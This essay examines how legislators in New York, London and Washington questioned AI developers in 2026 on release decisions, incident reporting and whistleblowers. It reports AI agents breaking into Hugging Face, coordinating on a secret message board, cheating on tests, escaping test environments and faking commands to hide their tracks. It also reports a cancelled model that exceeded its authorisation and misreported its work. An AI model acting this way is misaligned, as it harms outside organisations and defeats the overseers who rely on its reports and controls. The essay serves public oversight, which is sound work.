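At hearings in New York and London in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told legislators that voluntary safety promises were not enough. Both had called for legislation before either hearing. In London, they also described what they would do if officials showed them convincing evidence that a model was dangerous. Google and Meta conceded less. No company agreed to let the result of an outside test determine whether it could release a model.

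### Four companies attend without a subpoena

The New York City Council questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 5 October, at what CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* described as a rare hearing of the full council. Council members also heard from outside experts, former employees of AI companies and British MP Jess Asato. Council speaker Julie Menin argued that the city had to act because the federal government was leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

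The council could enforce a subpoena in court, which gave every company a reason to accept its invitation. It subpoenaed only SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The other four companies probably had further reasons to attend, because the same four sent witnesses to London eight days later, where MPs had little practical means of forcing them to. The council was also considering ten AI bills, and a company that expected some to pass would want a say in their wording.

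### Would a failed test stop a release?

Menin asked the four witnesses, who were under oath, to promise that their companies would not release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, none of them accepted those terms.

Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI came closest to a concession. Dwyer said the company would not release models it did not consider safe, and that outside evaluators and the American and British governments took part in its testing. Dwyer added that OpenAI had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again if necessary.

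The other three talked mainly about how they assess risk. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company had worked for four years on quantifying risks, including those in biology and cybersecurity, and publishes estimates of how likely some threats are. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process, but did not say a bad result would stop a release. Alice Friend of Google said the company uses set frameworks to look for dangerous capabilities, but that science could not yet support precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta described several layers of safeguards and, when asked to quantify the risks, did not want to be imprecise.

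Dwyer's promise and the rule Menin demanded differ on who decides whether a model can be released. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model can plan a cyberattack that the previous one could not. Menin's rule would require the developer to hold the model back until it passed. Dwyer's promise would allow OpenAI to add a filter, judge the model safe and release it the next day without asking the evaluator to check it again.

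The companies could reasonably object to Menin's wording. Developers design some tests to find the point at which a model fails, so a promise covering every test could block almost every release. The demand, as reported, also did not specify who would choose the evaluators or what result would count as a failure. But Friend's answer undermines the companies' alternative. If nobody can calculate the risk of catastrophe, a developer's assurance that its model is safe is also a judgement, and the public has good reason to want people who aren't selling the product involved in that judgement.

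Even a plain yes would have had limited legal force, because perjury requires lying under oath, and a company that sincerely makes a promise and breaks it a year later has not lied. Dwyer's statement that OpenAI had delayed earlier releases carries more legal risk, because it is a claim about the past that the council could check.

Menin's demand also covered only releases. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was worried about what happens before release. He told the council that AI systems would soon be "capable of improving themselves" by doing research that people used to do. If so, the most dangerous model might be one that a developer uses internally and never releases.

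Before the hearing, Coxon had warned that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030, CBS News noted. Coxon's narrower claim about research has better support. In October the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration, and Anthropic broadly agreed. AI that speeds up a company's research is still some way short of AI that improves itself unaided, but none of the companies' New York promises would apply to either.

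### SpaceXAI testifies after a threat of court action

SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, answered the council's subpoena with a letter saying that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. Nobody from the company came on 5 October. According to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*, the council gave formal notice that it would ask the New York State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena, and SpaceX agreed to testify two days after the council announced this.

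This is the clearest effect of a legislature's legal powers in either city. The subpoena alone had failed, but the company changed its mind within days of being threatened with court action. SpaceX had also listed its shares in June, so it had little to gain from a public court fight about Grok.

The council had called for Elon Musk or another representative of the AI business, but on 16 October SpaceX instead provided Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its director of global government affairs, who answered the council's technology committee by video. She described the company as focused on safety. Menin called the testimony unacceptable and hard to believe, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*.

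Menin disbelieved it for two reasons. She had used Grok to make sexualised images of herself within seconds, and the tool offered to make them more explicit. Devin Kim, one of the first employees of Musk's AI business, had also told the committee that the company considered tasteful nudes acceptable. Menin's test could not show why Grok produced such images, but if Kim's testimony is accurate, some of the images resulted from company policy and not from a faulty filter.

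SpaceX had dismissed Kim, who may therefore have had a grievance. But Castillo Madrid avoided questions about the dismissal, so council members did not hear the company's account of it. To settle the matter, a committee could ask for the written rules on nudity that applied when X launched the editing button. The company provided a witness under threat of court action, but no promise to change Grok was reported.

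### Two companies in London back mandatory rules

The British hearing was a late addition. On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, welcomed three ministers to the "final panel" of its AI inquiry, according to the transcript in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Over the following weeks OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Coxon resigned. On 22 September Byrne wrote to invite OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on 13 October.

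The letters contained ten questions. They covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal liability of executives who approve a release, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. The committee also asked whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model and loss of human control. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that the committee asked for written answers before the hearing.

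At the hearing, Anthropic's head of European policy, Liam Booth-Smith, said rules for AI companies should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon, his counterpart at OpenAI, was more cautious, saying that some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models.

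Google DeepMind and Meta did not endorse mandatory rules. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the company's priority was to work on standards. In September, the company had supported Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown, which might have suggested a broader position, though developers could coordinate without a law. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors and so was not starting from scratch.

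Sherman's argument works better for uses of AI than for releases. A bank's regulator can examine how the bank uses a chatbot. But British regulators have no power to test a model before its release or to block the release if the risk is unacceptable, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out in September. Existing law mostly applies once someone deploys a system, and it places more responsibility on users than on designers.

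OpenAI and Anthropic supported legislation before the committee's hearing. Anthropic had called for binding tests in June, and OpenAI had asked the US Congress for national rules on 9 September. Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* reports that, before Byrne's letters went out, Duff Gordon told British politicians that OpenAI supported stricter regulation of the few companies building the most powerful systems. He wanted smaller companies to be exempt. The hearing put these positions on the parliamentary record, along with the other two companies' reluctance.

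Byrne told *Wired* that the session was meant to expose the companies' disagreements and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A chair who has already decided that a law is necessary may ask fewer questions about how a company made a particular release decision, but the most useful answers here were about the companies' future conduct.

### Promises to act on official warnings

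MPs asked what OpenAI and Anthropic would do if AISI or an intelligence agency (MI5, MI6 or GCHQ) warned them about a model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model from the market if any of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was unsafe. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would look into the warning immediately and give it the highest priority. If OpenAI controlled the model, it could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release it, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

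Anthropic's promise is firmer, because Booth-Smith said what the company would do, whereas Duff Gordon, in this report, described what OpenAI could do. OpenAI's promise is broader in one respect, because it mentions training and so could apply to a model the company had not yet released.

Both promises depend on the company finding the evidence convincing. In June, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 on the Commerce Department's order while disputing the evidence behind it. If the same warning had come from AISI, which cannot issue orders, Anthropic could have left the model running without breaking its London promise.

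The witnesses also warned that they do not always control their models. Duff Gordon pointed out that other companies sometimes make OpenAI's models available on infrastructure that OpenAI may not fully control. A developer may therefore need a cloud provider's cooperation to shut down a copy that runs outside its own service, which partly answers Menin's question in New York about how a kill switch would work.

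The contracts between developers and cloud providers would show how large the gap is. A contract could let the developer require the cloud provider to suspend a model within hours, or guarantee the provider's customers access for a year. Byrne's committee would learn more from those clauses than from another general promise. It could also ask the cloud providers the same question, since they might have to carry out the shutdown.

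### AISI cannot block a release

Officials at the London hearing admitted that nobody in Britain could enforce such promises. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, so it cannot stop a company from releasing one the institute considers dangerous. MPs asked whether the whole system was voluntary. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, replied that for the moment it was.

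AISI also relies on the companies for the evidence that might persuade them to withdraw a model. AISI said in a letter published in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

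A company could therefore promise to act on AISI's evidence about a model and then deny AISI access to the model. The intelligence agencies might still learn of a danger by other means, perhaps from criminals' use of a released model, but withdrawing the model then would be too late to prevent the first harm.

Companies may be more willing to cooperate with AISI because it cannot block a release. This makes it less risky for a developer to show AISI an unfinished model, and AISI can then suggest fixes before launch. But this arrangement gives the least protection when a company disagrees with AISI about a serious danger.

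In a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. De Zoete's public answers in October were therefore some progress, though MPs learned little from them about particular models.

The government did not change the system after the hearing. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A Conservative MP, David Reed, asked the Foreign Office whether it had discussed with the United States a proposed power to halt AI development on safety grounds. Replying on 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), the minister mentioned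 regular contact with Washington and AISI's continuing tests but did not say whether the two governments had discussed that power.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had recently scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment". Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. He called the decision evidence that OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

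OpenAI made that decision itself, before either hearing. It had planned to release the model in October through ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the launch after its researchers found problems in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed this on Monday 28 September without giving a new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

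Explaining the decision, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them clearly what it had done. It was also more deceptive than the previous model in internal tests and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this was risky, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

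Jain's reasons differ slightly from Duff Gordon's. A model that refuses too little carries out harmful requests, whereas Jain was worried about a model that does things nobody requested and then misreports them. Duff Gordon may simply have been summarising a technical decision for MPs, but the difference matters for working out which test the model failed, and MPs would need the results to do that.

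Legislators probably had little direct influence on the cancellation. No known letter had asked OpenAI to hold back this model, and the company had strong reasons of its own to cancel it. Agents that exceeded their authority had just broken into Hugging Face, and customers would not want a coding assistant that misreports its work. The timing does not rule out some legislative influence, since the cancellation became public six days after Byrne's letters and two days before a US Senate hearing on OpenAI's July breach.

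Scrutiny may have influenced the decision indirectly. OpenAI knew that its executives would soon have to answer questions about agents that overstepped their limits, and launching a model that month with the same fault would have been hard to defend. OpenAI also gave up relatively little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep offering it.

The cancellation resembles a grade 4 correction, but the evidence suggests that internal tests caused it, not outside exposure. OpenAI could have accepted part of Menin's demand with little change to its practice, because a week before the New York hearing it had already held back a model that failed the company's own tests. The demand also called for giving the same weight to evaluators OpenAI had not chosen, which would have changed its practice.

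### None of the answers was binding

The companies' answers in the two cities include conditional promises and refusals, but no binding commitments about a release.

| What legislators asked for or heard | Company and place | Result | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release of a model the company considers unsafe | OpenAI, New York | Conditional promise | Whether the model is safe |
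| Withdrawal of a model on official evidence of danger | Anthropic, London | Conditional promise | Whether the evidence is convincing |
| A halt to training, deployment or release after an official warning | OpenAI, London | Conditional promise | Whether to halt, if it controls the model |
| No release after a failed internal test or one by evaluators the company did not choose | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, New York | No company accepted | Whether a failed test matters |
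| Support for mandatory rules | Google DeepMind and Meta, London | Not given | How far to follow voluntary standards |
| Attendance on 5 October | SpaceXAI, New York | Refused, then testified on 16 October | Whom to send |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for mandatory rules is a political position and commits neither company to a particular decision unless a legislature passes the law. All the promises are grade 1 corrections at most, because the witnesses announced no change to a product or a governing document, and Dwyer was partly describing what OpenAI said it already did.

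A company could make its promise more binding by writing it into its published safety framework, since California can then penalise a large developer for breaking it. Anthropic, for example, could name the agencies whose warnings it will act on, set a deadline for its decision and commit to suspending the model while it examines the evidence. A temporary suspension would be easier to promise than a permanent withdrawal, and would keep the model out of use while the company disputed the evidence.

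### The committee asks for a law and for a report

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop unsafe development and deployment. Developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee, too, found that they judge for themselves whether they have met their safety thresholds, which differ between developers.

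The select committee recommended a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a deployment and pause high-risk training and testing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable. This division of roles might preserve some of the companies' willingness to cooperate with AISI, though they would know that AISI's findings could lead to an order from the regulator. By convention, the government should reply by 18 January 2027.

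On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic, on the committee's behalf, for the full version of METR's report on the use of AI in Anthropic's research, which the company had redacted before publication. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December in a reply titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

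The objection has some force, since publishing research methods that speed up AI development could worsen the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow, but it is a weaker argument against private disclosure to a committee. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and writing that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety. If Anthropic refused again, it would have to explain why it trusts METR with the information but not a committee of MPs.

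## How do legislators learn enough to ask the right questions?

Most of what legislators know about AI models comes from the developers and their employees, outside evaluators and journalists. Legislators usually start asking questions only after something has gone wrong, and their questions are most precise when one of these sources has already published details.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

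McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) described two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", members inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions, and members step in when someone complains. Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little, but McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members had good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols take a lot of time and often find violations that bother nobody, whereas people who complain have already done much of the work of identifying the problem and will be grateful for help.

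Legislators have mostly overseen AI developers by responding to alarms. Hawley opened an investigation of Meta the day after Reuters published the company's chatbot rules, and members of Congress wrote to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Alarms work reasonably well for public chatbots but badly for internal tests, which outsiders rarely see. They also help little if the first failure is a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone release a pathogen.

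METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has come closest to a patrol so far. In May 2026 it published a report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had given it access to their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping a test environment or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two months before the Hugging Face breach became public, a committee that had read the report could have asked all four companies how they contained their tests. METR needed the companies' consent, but a legislature with subpoena power could also patrol a company without it.

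### What a senator can learn from public sources

Blumenthal relied on public sources for the September letter to OpenAI. The footnotes cite METR's assessment of the breach, a *New York Times* article, a website about the agents' posts on an abandoned German site, a discussion on the forum Hacker News and two posts on X. Blumenthal learned enough from these sources to ask why OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages, and whether the outside investigators had seen the full logs. The sources would help much less in judging whether OpenAI's answers were complete.

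Company reports can be useful because a company cannot easily dispute its own admissions, such as the timeline behind Hawley's charge against OpenAI. OpenAI's 37-page report covered events before and after the attack, while METR's 91-page report concentrated on a single week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, so legislators should not assume that the two reports confirm each other.

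Journalists can uncover what a company has not published, but they often cannot prove it. Reuters reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier OpenAI tests. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to describe each case, and Casar later complained that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the cases.

Mandatory incident reports would make legislators less dependent on leaks. California already requires them, but no general federal requirement existed when Representative Suhas Subramanyam discussed the breach with reporters. He believed it was unprecedented but added, "I can't know for sure because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary." He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill to create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express'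 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's assessment of the Hugging Face breach gave outsiders more access to a frontier developer's internal records than any committee is known to have had. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses that the three took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

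OpenAI at first planned to give the investigators two days and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this was enough, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' secret message board and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

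This evidence allowed METR's investigators to correct the public account of the agents' motives. The House Democrats, drawing on OpenAI's early disclosures, had written that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR found that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. These agents had worked out how to produce the right answer by cheating, but believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

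| Subject | What METR established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | What agents did in May and June, and after 13 July |
| Motive | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | How training produced this behaviour |
| Concealment | At least 7% of transcripts contained some faked commands | Whether subtler faking escaped notice |
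| OpenAI's conduct | Outside the agreed scope | Whether its safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate |

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions. One, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a fair question, though the answer could shift some blame away from the models.

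OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. It removed some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that METR needs good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but the investigators stood by their findings.

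Another problem was that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Hjalmar Wijk of METR told reporters that Sol was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

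Hawley used both the investigators' findings and the gaps in them. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he cited the agents' coordination as evidence of danger in his letter to OpenAI, then complained that the investigators had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". MeriTalk reported that he also asked for the agreements governing the investigators' work, which would show what OpenAI had refused to let them examine.

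Hawley's complaints about redactions and access to the main model need qualifying. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not query the model after the shutdown either, so it would be more useful to ask under what conditions the company could safely switch it back on for investigators. The investigators did mark a redaction about the model's training, but their statement on redactions suggests that little else important to their conclusions was missing.

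METR's list of subjects it had not examined may be as valuable to a committee as its findings. Casar used the list to question OpenAI, asking whether the company had identified every unauthorised action and noting that METR had left open whether the breach was part of a broader pattern.

### OpenAI dismisses METR's main contact

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways the week before with Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

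Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied leaking intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three researchers wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

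OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to having them work inside the company, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

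Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation and the rules it applied. A committee could ask to see both in private. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees who work with outside evaluators, because those employees do not know exactly what the three did wrong. Contracts with the evaluators could help by specifying what employees may share.

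Legislators have reason to care about this because they rely on such employees even when no one testifies. Blumenthal's letter cited a post by Korbak for the statement that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. The citation shows how a technical employee's public explanation can end up in a senator's questions, though it does not suggest that the letter led to the dismissal.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients it covers, so it may offer little help to an employee fired for talking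 to them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide, including those who take their concerns to a member or committee of Congress. It would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law, which matters because many release decisions are legal. If this Congress does not pass the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

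### What Congress lost in 1995

A committee also needs people who can understand the evidence it receives. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff studied emerging technologies for its committees. In 1995, the new Republican majority closed the office and cut committee staff.

Committees that had relied heavily on the OTA drew less on outside experts after it closed, instead of inviting more to make up for the loss. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, compared these committees with others before and after the closure, using records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Their share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees. Those witnesses had made up 7.3% of the total before the closure, so the drop was about 1.8 percentage points. One likely explanation is that committees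 need knowledgeable staff to find good experts and prepare questions for them. The staff cuts make it harder to say how much of the drop came from losing the OTA itself.

Congress has rebuilt some of its capacity to assess technology. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that writes technology assessments. Committees can also hire their own specialists, as Maggie Hassan was trying to do after the 2026 elections. A general assessment of AI would help a committee draft a law, but the committee would need its own specialist to read a developer's test results in the weeks around a release.

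### Who gets to testify

Government officials made up about a quarter of witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data. Corporations supplied 8.9%, universities and think tanks 8.5%, and trade associations 6.5%. Committees invited more researchers and officials when they were exploring a subject without a bill. Once they had a bill to consider, they turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. A committee that wants to understand how developers test their models should therefore probably hold a hearing before its members commit to a bill.

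The researchers also counted words associated with analysis in House testimony from 1997 to 2016. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used these words most, and unaffiliated citizens were among those who used them least. But officials used only about 32 more of them than citizens did in a typical testimony of 1,923 words, and the method could not measure whether an analysis was correct. It would also undervalue testimony from someone like Megan Garcia, who could tell senators how a chatbot had affected her son but would probably use few such words.

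When the president belonged to the other party, committees invited relatively fewer government officials and more witnesses from universities and think tanks. The new Democratic committees in Washington will be in that position from January 2027. If the pattern holds, they may hear less from the Commerce Department's testing centre, although its staff have examined models before release and most academics have not. The finding comes from hearings on legislation, so it may not apply to investigations, where committees may be keener to question the administration's officials.

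### Speeches instead of questions

Members also use hearings to send political messages, which political scientists call grandstanding. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park (2021) had people compare samples of members' statements, then trained a program on their judgements to score how strongly each statement in thousands of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 conveyed a political message. Most low-scoring statements were procedural remarks or requests for information. Park found more grandstanding among members with little power over legislation, such as those in the minority party when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

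Voters seem to reward grandstanding. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) reports later research by Park, who found that members who grandstanded more than in the previous Congress tended to gain vote share. Comparing members with their own past behaviour rules out some other explanations, such as lasting differences between districts, but not all of them. For example, members whose popularity was already rising might feel freer to make speeches.

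Legislators also grandstand more in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to carry them out, according to *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024). This is a drawback of relying on fire alarms, because a hearing called after a scandal is nearly always about a problem. A committee could reduce grandstanding by having staff lawyers question technical witnesses in private first, or by holding a later hearing on whether the company had made the changes it promised.

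Members can go into more detail in a letter than in a few minutes at a hearing. Park found that minority-party members grandstand the most, yet the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August, when they were in the minority, asked some of the most precise questions about the breach.

### A weak question and a precise one

Even that letter contained some weak questions. In one, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would guarantee the breach could not happen again. The equivalent question about a release would be "Will you promise not to release an unsafe model?" A company can say yes without defining "unsafe", disclosing a test result or naming anyone who made the decision. OpenAI's witness in New York gave roughly this answer in October.

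The same letter, which Representative Casar's office published, also contains a much better question. The members asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved under its safety framework, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom", and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. Adapted to OpenAI's release of 3 September, the question would be: "When did you classify GPT-6 Astra under your framework, at what level, and who approved it? Which safeguards did that level require, and which of them were not working at launch?"

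A truthful answer could show that OpenAI classified the model too late or launched it without a safeguard its own framework required. Investigators could check the answer against dated records, and California could penalise a breach of the framework. The company could still avoid discussing whether the framework sets the right thresholds or overlooks some dangers, and whether employees objected to the launch. It could also name an internal committee as the decision-maker, so legislators would need to ask who sat on the committee and how each person voted.

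OpenAI did not answer the original question. But the question was specific enough that Casar could state in his follow-up letter exactly what was missing from the response, and a committee with subpoena power could demand the classification record by name.

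## What gives a hearing consequences after it ends?

For a hearing to have consequences, someone has to act on the answers afterward by passing a law, suing the company or opening an official investigation. In the autumn of 2026 Congress had little chance of passing a law on AI releases, which made its questions easier for developers to ignore. State attorneys general and the European Commission already had legal powers over developers and were beginning to use them, mostly without legislators' help.

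### Senators negotiate a power to block releases

In September 2026 three senators tried to write a law that would let the government act on evidence of danger. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Their proposal would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

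A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described how the duty might work. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. If a Senate hearing revealed that a developer had skipped a safety test before a launch, the secretary could demand an explanation and have the auditors run the test, which might delay the launch. But the senators had not agreed how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

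The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of a model to design nuclear or biological weapons, so developers stood to gain from it. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. On 16 September a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders with its minimum terms. It wanted the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to examine models before companies deployed them internally or externally, and states to remain free to go further.

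Congress's own inquiries did little to start these talks. Reuters linked the talks to reports of AI agents hacking outside systems and to warnings from researchers who had left the companies. Thune and Klobuchar were also building on a bill from the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned OpenAI about its July breach, were promoting a different bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Hawley's subcommittee could expose a failure, but it could not decide whether Cruz's committee voted on a remedy.

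### The talks stall

On 10 September, senators seemed ready to introduce the Senate's main AI safety bill within a week or so (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Six days later, the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hawley held the hearing on OpenAI's breach the next day, with the bill still stalled.

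President Trump had already made a law unlikely. In mid-September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said the government already had enough power over the companies, which suggested he would not sign new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies "can self-police". On 29 September, after he and Trump had lunch with AI executives at the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise a bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

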